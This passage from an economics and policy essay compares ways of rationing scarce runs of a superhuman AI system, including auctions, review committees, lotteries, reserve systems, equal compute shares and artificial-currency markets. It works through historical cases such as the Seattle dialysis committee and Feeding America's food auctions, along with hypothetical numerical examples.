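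Independent review caught some of the excess. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the war programme, describes supply officers who tried to finish equipment in 1942 that would have sat in storage for two years. Some shipyards had steel they could not use for 18 months, while the navy urgently needed escort ships to fight submarines.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff find no sign that the plan accelerated American weapons production, although many historians credit it with the enormous rise in 1943. They show that monthly output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July, and they give more credit to the profits that firms could make from war contracts. The plan is therefore a useful example of how to divide a scarce supply, but poor evidence that doing so raises output. It also took eight months from announcement to full operation, and the worst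 shortages had largely passed by then. A shortage of runs on a new system could end just as quickly.

### The Seattle dialysis committee

Dialysis cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. In 1962 it cost $15,000 a year per patient, and Seattle's new centre had room for only a few. Alexander (1962) described in Life magazine how a committee of seven volunteers chose the patients. The members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. Doctors first excluded medically unsuitable patients and advised the committee to reject children and anyone over 45. One of the doctors said the committee had no other guidelines.

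The committee considered only residents of Washington state and compared their income, wealth, education, occupation, family and potential. In one debate, which Alexander reconstructed with the members' help, the surgeon took a candidate's church work as a sign of moral strength. The labour leader argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than one with six. The committee chose ten of the first 17 patients it considered, and the other seven died, according to Governing, a magazine about state and local government.

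Critics called the committee a "God panel". Ross (2012), in *God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America*, writes that bioethicists condemned its main criterion, a patient's "social worth", as highly discriminatory, and that it proved subjective in practice. The members chose not to learn the patients' names, but this did little to prevent bias because the criteria favoured people with money, good jobs and conventional lives. The members also kept their own names secret, which protected them from pressure but meant that the public could not hold them to account.

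Congress ended this form of rationing in 1972 by paying for treatment for nearly everyone who needed it. The programme grew from 10,000 patients at a cost of $280m when it began to 382,000 patients at a cost of $39.5bn by 2008. No government could expand the supply of runs that easily in the first months of a new system. Judging patients by their social value continued elsewhere. CBHD's *When Will We Ever Learn* describes a South African committee that applied such criteria to 2,442 people who needed dialysis.

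Ranking runs by social benefit is different, though it may sound uncomfortably similar, because an allocator can judge the question instead of the person. A new vaccine saves the same lives whoever asked for it. The allocator can't separate the two when public applicants want help with their own illnesses or lawsuits, because ranking their questions would mean ranking the people. A screened lottery seems better for them.

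### The time that review takes

According to Zachariadis and colleagues, the main limit on allocating more projects in Britain's research-computing services is reviewers' time, not hardware. Operators told them that allocation reviews took roughly 60 to 100 person-hours. One service, DiRAC, assesses about 67 applications a round and judges scientific merit and computing needs separately. If the operators' figure covers a round of that size, each application gets roughly an hour to an hour and a half. A full cycle still takes months, because a technical team, a committee and the people who issue the awards must each finish their part.

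INCITE is no faster. Applications for 2027 closed on 15 June 2026, and the programme expected to announce awards in November. If it keeps the same timetable next year, a researcher who has an idea in July 2026 may have to wait until January 2028 for a large award. The computing centres' directors can grant smaller amounts of time year-round.

The reviewers' pay is a minor cost. At $500 an hour, 100 hours of work would cost $50,000, while one of the ministry's runs is worth $80m to society. Delay is a much larger cost. If, as before, a four-month wait halves the value of the ministry's runs and reduces the value of the drug company's by 5%, a perfect decision would produce $675m instead of $900m. That is still more than the auction's $525m, but a lottery that excluded only the trading firm would produce an average of $633m almost immediately.

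Reviewers could avoid much of the delay by starting while the developer is still training the system, though they would have to guess its capabilities. Zachariadis and colleagues recommend a quicker route for small and exploratory requests. But no committee could review everyday use, because reviewing 100,000 requests at an hour each would take 50 people a year.

### The case for letting officials decide

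Officials can consider people who have not applied for compute, such as the patients who would gain most from the drug company's runs. Using surcharges and subsidies to correct an auction would require the same kind of judgement.

Officials can also give reasons for a decision and lose their jobs over it. Holding them accountable in this way requires publishing their names, criteria and reasons, and giving someone the power to remove them. A company board may not face anyone with that power if a few shareholders control the votes.

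A committee doesn't need especially good judgement to outperform the simpler rules. Suppose it makes the best choice with probability p and otherwise picks two of the four claimants at random. The expected benefit in millions of dollars is

900p + 487.5(1 − p)

This is more than the auction's $525m if the committee is right at least 10% of the time. But if it gives the runs to the trading firm and the public applicants whenever it fails to make the best choice, the expected benefit is

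900p + 75(1 − p)

and the committee has to be right about 55% of the time to match the auction. Random mistakes do much less damage than consistent favouritism, so an allocator should probably worry more about reviewers' loyalties than about their brilliance.

| Committee's choice | What could lead to it | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Drug company and ministry | Perfect judgement | $900m |
| Drug company and public applicants | Doubts about the ministry's competence | $550m |
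| Trading firm and drug company | Lobbying by the richest claimants | $525m |
| Ministry and public applicants | Distrust of private companies | $450m |
| Trading firm and ministry | Underestimating the medicine | $425m |
| Trading firm and public applicants | Favouritism | $75m |

### Knowledge that officials lack

The economist Friedrich Hayek objected to central planning because the knowledge it requires is scattered among countless people, who know their own circumstances but could never report them all to a planner. Prices let people act on what they know without reporting it. Altman expressed a similar view when he remarked that planning the use of compute nearly always turns out badly.

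Research computing provides some support for the objection. Zachariadis and colleagues found that users know more about their jobs than the scheduler does. One director told them that the amount of science an allocation produces is "poorly correlated with the allocation units being used", and that most users lack the specialist knowledge needed to predict it.

The wartime record also supports Hayek. The War Production Board tried to set the supply of materials for each plant separately, in a scheme that covered some 10,000 large contractors. Within about a month of making that scheme compulsory, the Board announced its replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan. The new plan controlled only three metals and left most decisions to the agencies and their contractors, so Landon-Lane and Rockoff see it as an admission that detailed planning didn't work.

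The objection is weaker for superhuman runs. A committee with ten runs to allocate has to compare a few large requests, not track thousands of parts through an entire economy. Much of the knowledge the committee lacks is about what an investigation will find, which the claimants don't know either.

Hayek's point applies more strongly to how claimants use their runs. A committee that told the drug company which molecules to study would probably do worse than the company's own chemists. The committee should instead decide who gets the runs, let the recipients choose how to use them, and take back any they don't use.

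### Lobbying and favouritism

The trading firm values five runs at $250m, so it could spend almost that much on lobbyists, donations or jobs for former officials and still profit. The ministry could spend at most $10m, and the public applicants $0.5m. If this spending decided the outcome, the trading firm and the drug company would get the runs, as in the auction, but the provider would not receive the money.

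An offer can also be harder to refuse than an ordinary bribe if it would help other applicants. The lawyer on the Seattle committee asked what the committee should do if someone very rich offered to finance the whole programme in return for treating one patient. The other members rejected the idea, although such a deal might have saved more lives. If the trading firm offered to pay for ten additional runs in return for five, the provider could meet all 20 requests. An allocator that wanted to allow such deals could publish the terms in advance and offer them to everyone, rather than negotiate in private.

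Another safeguard is to let claimants examine one another's requests. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) gave each agency that wanted metal a representative on the committee that divided it, but left the decision to the board's vice chairman. Rivals are good at spotting exaggeration, but a claimant without a representative is at a disadvantage, and a pool of public applicants is much less likely to have one than a large company. The committee's members might also agree to approve each other's requests, leaving less for everyone else.

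### Reading every question

Somebody has to read requests to rank them by benefit. A request can reveal which molecule a drug company is studying, where a ministry fears an outbreak, or what a defendant's lawyers consider the weakness in their case. The reviewers best able to judge the drug company's request might work for its competitors.

INCITE forbids applicants from putting proprietary information in their proposals, although it allows secret commercial research on the machines if the company pays the full cost. This protects secrets, but an applicant may have to leave out the most persuasive part of its case. Under other rationing rules, the people who allocate the runs don't have to see the question, although the provider's computers still process it.

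An allocator that reads every question can block the ones it dislikes. A government could reject an investigation into its own misconduct, and a developer could reject one into the safety of its own models. Either could say other requests had more merit, and outsiders would find this hard to disprove when most requests fail anyway. Some claimants would stop asking such questions because they would not want the allocator to know they were interested.

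Confidentiality rules and independent reviewers would reduce the danger. Claimants could also describe their questions in general terms, but the committee would then rank them less accurately. Allocating some runs by lottery after a safety check, outside the committee's control, may protect unwelcome inquiries more reliably.

### Letting an AI system rank the requests

An AI system could apply the same instructions to thousands of requests a day, removing the delay that makes committees unsuitable for most requests. It could also return only a score, so that no human reviewer would see the questions. An ordinary model might be good enough for much of the sorting.

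Using a superhuman system to rank the requests would take compute from the claimants. If the ranking used one of the ten runs, the best division of the other nine would produce $820m, still $332.5m more than the simple lottery's average. The ranking could therefore be well worth the run it used, even if it were only moderately accurate.

People would still have to choose the criteria. Zachariadis and colleagues consulted operators, policymakers and support staff, who disagreed about whether fairness meant scientific merit, shares in proportion to funding, equal access or national priorities. Whoever wrote the model's instructions would settle that disagreement, perhaps without anyone else noticing. If that person worked for the developer, the model could favour the developer's partners while appearing neutral.

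Claimants would also learn to tailor their requests to the model. If they had access to a similar model, their own agents could test thousands of versions of a request and submit the one with the highest score. Zachariadis and colleagues warn that asking users to declare how urgent their work is encourages exaggeration, which software would make more convincing. Human reviewers have biases too, but theirs are probably more varied than a single model's.

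A provider could test for some of these problems by submitting the same request under different names, or by giving a few runs to low-ranked claimants and following the results. Long investigations would take years to provide much evidence, and the provider would probably have replaced the model by then.

Human approval of the final list would help only if the people approving it could judge the ranking. A superhuman system might rank an obscure question first for reasons that no committee member could follow. The members would then have to accept or overrule the ranking without knowing which was wiser, and anyone who heard an appeal would have the same difficulty.

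## Set-asides and equal shares

A committee that ranks all requests on one list has to decide whether an epidemic plan matters more than a new drug, a mathematical proof or a lawsuit. With a set-aside, the allocator first decides how many runs each group of claimants can have, then compares requests only within each group. Equal shares require no comparison, because everyone gets the same entitlement whatever they plan to do with it.

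### Reserve systems

Economists call a scheme with set-asides a reserve system. Planners divide the supply into categories, then set the number of units and the order of priority for each. Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues (2020) proposed a reserve system for medical supplies early in the Covid-19 pandemic, in *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments*. Most official guidelines at the time used a priority system, which is a reserve system with only one category, so each ventilator or dose goes to the next patient on a single list.

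Many ethicists wanted to give health workers priority for ventilators, because they take risks for others and can save more patients once they recover. A single priority list made this difficult, and planners in New York and Minnesota had considered the idea before the pandemic and given up. The group at the top of a single list comes first for every ventilator, and New York's task force feared that none would be left for anyone else, including children. With a reserve, a state could give health workers first claim on, say, a fifth of its ventilators and ignore occupation for the rest. By 2022 more than a dozen states and local governments had used reserves in the early stages of vaccine distribution, according to *Reserve System Design for Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic* (Pathak, Persad and colleagues, 2022).

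A provider with ten runs could reserve three for public health and three for basic science, and auction the other four. Doctors could rank the health requests and scientists the science requests, and neither group would have to weigh lives saved against scientific merit. But whoever chose the numbers would still be deciding how much health matters compared with science, once for the whole supply instead of request by request.

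Pathak and colleagues suggest publishing a cutoff for each category, the rank of the last successful claimant. Rejected claimants could then check that nobody ranked below them in a category received one of its units. Pathak and colleagues also require, at a minimum, that no unit sits idle while someone eligible for it goes without.

The favoured group may not use its whole reserve. In India, government jobs reserved for Scheduled Castes, groups that have historically faced discrimination, cannot go to anyone else even if too few members apply. The same rule for runs would leave chips idle during a shortage. A provider could instead release unclaimed runs to everyone after a deadline, but if it can sell those runs for $30m each, it gains by making the application form harder to complete. An outside body should probably handle the applications.

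A reserve can also reward useful behaviour. Pathak and colleagues describe a hypothetical category for people who have helped save others, for example by donating a kidney to a stranger. A provider could similarly reserve one or two runs for claimants who published their earlier answers, which would partly offset the advantage that publishing gave their competitors.

### The order of filling

Someone who qualifies for both a reserved place and an open one needs only one of them. Which one they take affects everybody else.

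Suppose five of ten places are reserved for non-profits. Eight non-profits and eight firms apply, and reviewers rank all 16 requests. Two non-profits rank in the top five, and the other six rank below every firm.

If the allocator fills the reserved places first, they go to the five best non-profits, including the two at the top. The other three non-profits then compete for the open places with eight firms that all rank above them, and get nothing. If the allocator fills the open places first, they go to the top five requests, which come from three firms and two non-profits. The reserved places then go to the next five non-profits.

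| Rule | Non-profits | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 2 | 8 |
| Reserved places first | 5 | 5 |
| Open places first | 7 | 3 |

Filling reserved places first is called a minimum guarantee, because non-profits that would have won a place anyway count towards the five. Filling open places first is called over-and-above, because non-profits get the five places in addition to any they win in open competition.

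From 1999, Boston's schools gave children living within walking distance priority for half the seats at each school. This was meant as a compromise between people who wanted neighbourhood schools and people who wanted choice. Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2013) found in *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* that the result was almost the same as having no neighbourhood priority. Only 3% of applicants for one of the main elementary entry years would have got a different assignment without it.

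Suppose a school has 100 seats, 50 of them reserved for the neighbourhood, and 100 children apply from inside the neighbourhood and 100 from outside. The school ranks all the children by a single random draw. If it fills the reserved seats first, the 50 highest-ranked local children take them. The remaining local children all have low ranks, so they lose the open seats to outsiders. The neighbourhood ends up with about 50 seats, the same as in an ordinary lottery. If the school fills the open seats first, local children win about 25 of them and then take all 50 reserved seats, which gives them about 75 in total.

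Dur and colleagues calculated that reversing the order in Boston would have sent 8.2% more of that year's children to a neighbourhood school. That is nearly three-quarters of the increase that would come from applying neighbourhood priority to every seat. After the finding entered the public debate, the city abolished the priority in 2013. In the later version of the paper, *Reserve Design* (2018), Dur, Kominers and colleagues concluded that changing the order can matter about as much as changing the size of the reserve.

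People who stand to gain from a reserve often don't notice that its effect depends on the order in which places are filled. In *Reversing Reserves*, Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez asked 1,013 members of a favoured group to choose between pairs of reserve systems, and paid them for picking the one that gave them the better chance. Many misunderstood the systems, which could lead them to support rules that served them poorly. A developer could therefore announce that half its runs were for non-profits, fill those runs first, and give up very little. A law or contract that requires a reserve should state the order in which runs are filled as well as the size of the reserve.

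### Reserving three runs for the ministry

In the ten-run example, the order in which runs are filled does not change the result of an auction, because the health ministry cannot afford to win an open run. The size of the reserve matters a great deal.

Suppose the provider gives the ministry three runs and auctions the other seven. The trading firm bids $50m for each of five runs and wins them all. The drug company bids $30m for each of five and wins two. The highest losing bid is now the drug company's $30m for a third run, so the clearing price rises from $2m to $30m. The total benefit falls from $525m to $465m.

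The total falls because the reserve takes runs from the lowest successful bidder, which is the drug company, while the trading firm keeps everything it had. In general,

change in total = runs reserved × (benefit of a reserved run − benefit of a run to the lowest successful bidder)

Here the total changes by 3 × ($80m − $100m), a loss of $60m. The reserve would raise the total if the trading firm were the lowest successful bidder. For example, if the drug company would pay $60m a run and the firm still only $50m, the firm would lose three runs and the total would rise by 3 × ($80m − $5m), or $225m.

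| Runs reserved for the ministry | Benefit if the trading firm bids most | Benefit if the drug company bids most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $525m | $525m |
| 3 | $465m | $750m |
| 5 | $425m | $900m |

If a provider can't change the bids, it can still change who the reserve is for. Suppose it reserves eight runs for health research and sells them within that group. The drug company buys five and the ministry three, the trading firm wins the two open runs, and the total is $750m. Limiting the trading firm to two runs while keeping three for the ministry has the same effect. Under either rule, somebody has to judge what claimants will use their runs for, which isn't necessary when the reserve is for one named ministry.

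The higher price might also make up for the lost benefit. Seven runs at $30m bring in $210m, compared with $20m before, so each extra dollar would have to do only about 32 cents more good than if the buyers had kept it. But the drug company has a strong reason to prevent this, because it gains nothing by paying $30m each for two runs that are worth $30m each to it. If it asks for only two runs, the highest losing bid becomes the ministry's bid of $2m each for two more runs. The same claimants still get the runs, but the drug company gains $56m and the provider collects only $14m.

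A provider that already sold runs at a posted price just under $30m would see no price increase and would lose almost $90m in sales by giving three runs away, so it seems unlikely to volunteer.

### Public research allotments

Governments already set computing aside for researchers, mostly by buying machines for them. The United States has the Energy Department's INCITE programme and the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). Lawfare puts NAIRR's capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, which it equates to roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The SpaceX data centre that Anthropic turned to in May has more than 40 times as many chips. Lawfare considers nearly all the major American programmes too small for large universities, let alone other groups that produce public goods.

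American researchers can also apply to a programme called ACCESS for credits, which they convert into time on different machines. The exchange rates come from benchmark tests, so an hour on a fast machine takes more credits than an hour on a slow one.

Zachariadis and colleagues describe four tiers of British research computers, rising from university clusters through regional centres and a national service to machines of international scale such as Isambard-AI. Researchers usually move up as their needs grow, but different bodies govern each tier, which fragments access. The national service, ARCHER2, ends in 2026, and its replacement in Edinburgh is due to start in 2027. Officials have proposed a single portal for all the machines.

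The returns on public computing look high. Zachariadis and colleagues cite an evaluation of one British research council's spending on supercomputers, which found benefits of £6.50 to £19.50 for each pound over ten years, but they warn that such studies are few and use inconsistent methods. The figure also doesn't show whether the same chips would have done more good for other users, which a government needs to know when chips are scarce.

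Researchers can run open models on a public allotment of chips, but not a superhuman system whose owner keeps the parameters secret. A government that wanted superhuman runs for its scientists would have to buy them at the market price, require the developer to reserve some, or persuade the developer to install the system on public machines. Buying is simplest, but the ministry's three runs would cost $90m at $30m each, and the governments of poor countries need such help most.

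### From universal basic compute to collective ownership

Sam Altman popularized the idea of equal shares. He had long supported universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody, but on the All-In podcast in 2024 he wondered whether "universal basic compute" might suit the future better. Everybody would get a share of the computing power behind GPT-7, then a hypothetical model, which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research (TechSpot). He thought that owning such a share would mean owning "part of the productivity" (Business Insider, *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*).

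In a February 2025 essay, *Three Observations*, Altman wrote that OpenAI was open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", though he thought making AI far cheaper might have the same effect. By spring 2026 he had moved further from cash and wanted "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". The newsletter nicolleweeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, reported these remarks and an April OpenAI policy paper that proposed a public investment fund to give all citizens a share of the gains from AI. Such a fund would pay out money, which would help someone who needs rent money more than AI answers, but it wouldn't give anyone a place in the queue for a run.

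TechSpot doubted that many people would welcome compute in place of monthly cash. The newsletter nicolleweeks agreed, noting that nobody can pay rent with compute. It also argued that a legislature funds cash benefits from taxes that voters can change, while a company could control an allowance of its own product. It called this "the difference between being a citizen and being a customer". The newsletter would rather tax AI companies and invest the money publicly, as Norway does with its oil revenue.

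The argument about rent is strongest against shares that people can't sell. If people can sell a share, it is worth at least the cash it would sell for, minus the trouble of selling it. The argument about control applies whether or not shares can be sold, because a company that hands out shares of GPT-7 also decides what GPT-7 will answer, how fast it runs, and when to release a newer model that makes those shares nearly worthless.

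The federal allowance proposed in Tech Policy Press would be valid with any certified provider, so no single company would control users' access. The money would come from a charge on the largest AI developers or from an existing American fund that subsidises telephone and broadband access. This protection works only if several companies sell systems that can answer a user's question, and in the first months of a superhuman system there may be only one.

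Altman's proposal also leaves open who would receive equal shares. At Stanford in 2024, he said it would become increasingly important to make AI training compute more equitably available around the world, and predicted that countries would want their own infrastructure (Stanford eCorner, *Global and Equitable AI Access*, 2024). Equal shares for countries would mean very unequal shares for people. If India and Iceland received the same amount, Iceland would have more than 3,000 times as much per person.

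### Access as social justice

The case for equal shares doesn't depend on Altman's motives. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) describes paying $20 a month for ChatGPT and repeatedly running out of usage, sometimes for days. The $100 plan offers five times as much, but O'Malley would have to give up other things to pay for it. This is a minor problem for O'Malley, but the same limit could do real harm to someone poorer once AI agents manage people's money or negotiate with the government over their benefits. O'Malley argues that the intelligence a person can bring to a task will depend on both their own brain and the compute they can afford, so income inequality will make people unequal in their ability to think.

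Everyday AI keeps getting cheaper, which resolves this worry for most uses, such as organising a calendar. But lower prices don't help a person whose opponent has a better system, and unequal help can matter a lot in legal cases. According to Tech Policy Press, having a lawyer reduces a person's chance of deportation by 35 percentage points.

O'Malley's argument therefore supports a guaranteed minimum for people in disputes more than it supports equal shares of everything. It also concerns modest amounts of compute. Sevilla's supply estimate covers about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Dividing that supply equally among eight billion people might give each person 216,000 tokens a day with short requests, enough to write two novels, or 5,400 tokens, a few pages, with the long inputs that agents need for big investigations.

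The thousand-agent job described earlier would use ten billion tokens. At 5,400 tokens a day each, about 5,000 people would have to pool their shares for a year to supply that many. An equal share could make a real difference to someone with an ordinary legal or medical question, but for a superhuman run it is useful mainly if pooled, donated or sold.

### Selling a share

In the ten-run example, giving each of the four claimants 2.5 runs produces a total of $487.5m if they may not trade. If they may trade, the trading firm and the drug company can buy the other two claimants' runs, as they could from lottery winners, and the total rises to $525m, the same as in the auction. Any price between $2m and $30m per run would clear this market.

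The important difference from the auction is that the ministry and the public applicants get the money instead of the provider. They receive $5m each at $2m a run, and almost $75m each at just under $30m a run.

But the ministry may refuse to sell, even for far more than the $2m it would pay for a run. It would pay so little because it has little money. To buy a run, it would have to cut services it already provides, perhaps vaccinations that do $40 of good for every dollar, so a run with a social benefit of $80m is worth buying only for less than $2m. If the ministry already owns the run, it doesn't need to cut anything. The money from selling would pay for additional services, which are probably less vital than the existing ones. If these do $4 of good for every dollar, the ministry should sell only for more than $20m. If they do $2 of good, it should hold out for $40m, which is more than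 the drug company would pay.

The same ministry can therefore rationally refuse to buy a run at $3m and refuse to sell one at $30m. It would also have a political reason not to sell, since a minister would have trouble explaining why a run meant for the country's epidemic plan went to a trading firm. So who owns the runs at the start can affect who ends up using them, even if trade is completely free.

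That isn't always good for the total benefit. If the ministry holds out for $40m, the two companies compete for the public applicants' 2.5 runs. The trading firm wins them at about $30m each, so the applicants receive $75m. The firm ends up with five runs, and the drug company and the ministry have 2.5 each. The total benefit is $475m, slightly less than if nobody had been allowed to trade.

Keeping the trading firm out has a much larger effect. The other three claimants then start with 3.3 runs each. The drug company and the ministry each want 1.7 more, and the public applicants have exactly enough to supply both. At a price below $2m, even the ministry can afford to buy, and trade leads to the best possible division of the ten runs.

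| Equal shares | Trading firm | Drug company | Ministry | Public applicants | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | $487.5m |
| Trade, everyone willing to sell | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | $525m |
| Trade, ministry holds out for $40m | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | $475m |
| Trade without the trading firm | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | $900m |

The total in the last row depends on the public applicants selling for less than $2m a run. They are short of money too, so they might ask for more. If they wanted $10m a run, only the drug company could buy from them and the total would be about $783m, still far above the other rows. The last row's total also depends on the trading firm staying out of the resale market, where it could offer the ministry up to $50m a run through an intermediary.

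A ban on trade would protect people who would otherwise sell their shares for too little. Few people would know what a share of a superhuman system was worth, and a buyer with access to the system could use it to work that out before making an offer. But most people have no question that needs thousands of dollars of compute, and a ban would leave their shares unused. Allowing people to lend or donate their shares, or to sell them only through a public exchange with posted prices, would probably be better than a ban or unrestricted trade.

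### Bidding with artificial money

Giving claimants a currency with no other use also lets them trade without letting wealth decide the outcome. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) defines a strict version, in which each buyer gets a fixed budget of credits and chooses how to spread them over the goods on offer. The credits have no value outside the scheme. Buyers can't save, exchange or transfer them, and no real money changes hands.

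The classic design comes from Hylland and Zeckhauser's *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions* (1979). Harvard had to assign new students to residential houses, and in 1977 it began giving as many students as possible their first choice. Administrators believed that many students responded by ranking a less popular house first, for fear of missing out on both that house and their favorite. Hylland and Zeckhauser wanted a method that gave people no reason to lie about their preferences.

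In their method, people buy chances of getting goods instead of the goods themselves. Suppose three people each need one of three places, A, B and C. The first two value A at 100, B at 10 and C at nothing. The third values A at 100, B at 80 and C at nothing. If they choose in random order, each has a one-third chance of each place. Each of the first two can expect a value of about 37, and the third can expect 60.

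Now suppose each person has one credit, and A costs two credits, B costs one and C is free. The first two people each spend their credit on a half chance of A, and take C if they don't get it. The third buys B. The chances add up to one person per place, and a draw decides which of the first two gets A. The expected values are now 50, 50 and 80, so everyone is better off. All three people rank the places in the same order, but what they buy also depends on how strongly they prefer A to B.

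Nobody envies anyone else's chances, because all three have the same budget and could have bought the same thing. If many people want each kind of place, no individual can affect the prices much, so people gain little from lying. An organiser can also combine credits with priorities. *A Pseudo-Market Approach to Allocation with Priorities* (He, Miralles and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which people with different priority face different prices in artificial money, which works as a flexible kind of set-aside.

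Despite these advantages, such markets are rare. According to *Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria* (2026), the main reason may be that the prices are very hard to compute. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) cites a market with only five people and five goods in which every exact solution includes an irrational price. This difficulty is probably not serious for runs, because a provider needs only approximate prices and can find them by holding an auction.

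A more serious difficulty is that credits help only when claimants have a choice about how to use them, such as spending them on different systems or saving them for later. In the ten-run example, the runs are identical and the credits have no other use, so every claimant would spend all of them and equal budgets would just produce 2.5 runs each.

Suppose one run is available this year and one next year. A ministry facing an epidemic values this year's run at $80m and next year's at $20m, while a drug company values either at $50m. If they toss a coin each year, the expected total is $100m. If each has 100 credits to last both years and a run takes 100 credits, the ministry uses its credits now and the company waits. The total rises to $130m, and neither has to reveal or prove what a run is worth to it.

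### Auctions for donated food

The best evidence on artificial money comes from Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to about 200 regional food banks. Until 2005 it allocated food by queue. The food bank at the front had four to six hours to accept or refuse a truckload of whatever had been donated, and refusing moved it back in the queue just as accepting did. The charity knew little about what the food banks already had, and once offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which had a warehouse full of them.

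*How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes the replacement, which Prendergast helped to design. Each food bank gets a budget of artificial money, called shares, in proportion to the number of poor people in its area. Twice a day, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads of food, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. At midnight the charity redistributes the shares spent that day, again according to need. Food banks can save shares or earn more by taking food that nobody wants.

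Many food bank directors disliked the idea of a market. One member of the design committee, John Arnold, announced at the start that he was a socialist and opposed it. The committee found that most of the worry was about details that might favour large food banks, so it changed them. Sealed bids kept large food banks from assigning someone to outbid the others at the last second, and small ones could borrow shares or bid jointly for part of a truckload. A committee could hear complaints, but nobody brought one in the years Prendergast studied. Arnold became one of the system's most enthusiastic users.

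The charity learned about preferences from the bids that it could not have guessed. A food bank could get 49 pounds of fresh produce for the price of one pound of cereal, mainly because most food banks already had plenty of produce. Those with good local donors bought small amounts of expensive food and often left shares unspent. This lowered prices for the others, and the food banks with the fewest supplies ended up with more of both cheap and expensive food than they had under the queue.

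*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022) estimates that the change raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115m a year, and saved another $16m a year in transport. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds of food per client than large ones. Donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds, though other causes may have contributed.

Altmann's *Choice by Design* used the bids from 2014 to 2017 to simulate what would have happened under the old queue. By this estimate, the auctions were as good for the food banks as receiving 32.7% more food, and 87.9% of them were better off. Both estimates depend on economic models of what food is worth to each food bank. But the models are quite different and the gain is large in both, so the general result is fairly convincing.

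Altmann also attributed about 36% of the gain to letting food banks show how much they wanted each load, and 48% to offering many loads at the same time. Under the queue, a food bank didn't know when its next offer would come, so it took food that others needed more. A provider of runs could get some of this benefit under almost any rule by collecting requests for a month and comparing them, instead of handing out each run as soon as chips became free.

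The auctions were still running in late 2025, when a Missouri food bank won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares but lost its bid for baby formula, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025). Marketplace also notes that such a market cannot remove the scarcity.

### Whether credits would suit runs

Computer scientists thought of this long before economists tried using it to allocate food. In 1968 Sutherland described an auction for computer time in which the price moved with demand and more important projects got better access. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues observed in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that similar projects have reappeared every few years without catching on.

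Prendergast gives two reasons why the food auctions worked where others might not. More than a million pounds of food arrives every day, so a food bank that loses one auction can expect another chance soon. Food banks also last for decades, so it makes sense for them to save shares. A credit market could also work well for thousands of hospitals or universities bidding every week for medium-sized investigations, since their position would be much the same.

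The first long runs on a new system are a harder case. If ten become available each year, a ministry that saves its credits may wait a year for another chance, and the government may have changed by then. The ministry also has to trust the developer to honour the credits later and not to issue so many new ones that the saved credits buy almost nothing. Feeding America protects its food banks from this kind of inflation by increasing the supply of shares only in line with the supply of food. A developer could tie credits to its capacity in the same way, but claimants would want an outside body to keep the accounts.

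Somebody also has to set the budgets. Feeding America could use poverty figures that nearly everyone accepted as a measure of need. No comparable figure exists for a drug company, a health ministry and a member of the public with a lawsuit. If an allocator set the budgets by the invented ratings used earlier, the total benefit would again be $645m. The auction would be easy to run, but setting the ratings would involve the same argument that a committee would have had.

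## How rationing could concentrate or spread power

Whoever controls any part of a rationing scheme, such as claimants' budgets, has power over everyone who applies. Claimants who receive runs also gain power, because they can turn the answers into money, political influence or weapons. A rule may limit the operator's power without limiting the recipients'. For example, an auction gives its operator little room to favour friends but can help the richest bidders get further ahead. A committee can send runs to poor claimants, but this gives its members power over who may ask what.

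### How a lead in compute can grow

Suppose two buyers have budgets of $60m and $40m. The provider divides its compute between them in proportion to their budgets, and each budget then grows by a percentage equal to the buyer's share of compute. The larger buyer gets 60% of the compute, so its budget grows by 60% to $96m, while the smaller buyer's grows by 40% to $56m. The larger buyer now has 63% of the money, so it gets 63% of the compute in the next round.

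If the provider splits half the compute equally and sells the other half, the larger buyer gets 25% of the total from the equal half and 30% from the sale. With 55% of the compute instead of 60%, it pulls ahead more slowly. In general,

leader's next share of money = s(1 + c) / [s(1 + c) + (1 − s)(2 − c)]

where s is its present share of the money and c its share of the compute.

| Rule | Leader's share at start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | Smaller buyer's final budget | Combined final budget |
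|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute sold | 60% | 63% | 67% | 72% | $102m | $364m |
| Half sold, half split equally | 60% | 62% | 63% | 65% | $120m | $347m |
| All split equally | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | $135m | $338m |

Even an equal split doesn't narrow the gap, because both budgets then grow by 50% a round. To narrow it, the provider would have to give the smaller buyer more than half the compute. In this model, an equal split leaves the smaller buyer with a third more money than a sale would, but it makes the combined budget 7% smaller.

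The leader's share grows only because its budget grows at a faster rate than its competitor's. If both budgets grew by 50% regardless of how much compute each buyer had, they would reach $90m and $60m, and the leader's share would stay at 60%. In the first round of the model, the leader has 1.5 times as much compute as its competitor but gains 2.25 times as much money, $36m compared with $16m. If 1.5 times the compute brought only 1.2 times the gain, say $24m compared with $20m, the leader's share would fall to 58%.

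### Whether larger users gain proportionally more

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cumulative advantage among AI developers. Compute enables better models, which attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. But a smaller developer can grow the same way, so this cycle widens the gap only if the leader grows faster.

Dwarkesh Patel gives two reasons why power might become concentrated. A developer with more users can spread the cost of training over more of them. And when compute is scarce, a developer with a slightly better model can charge a much higher markup, because it earns more from each chip.

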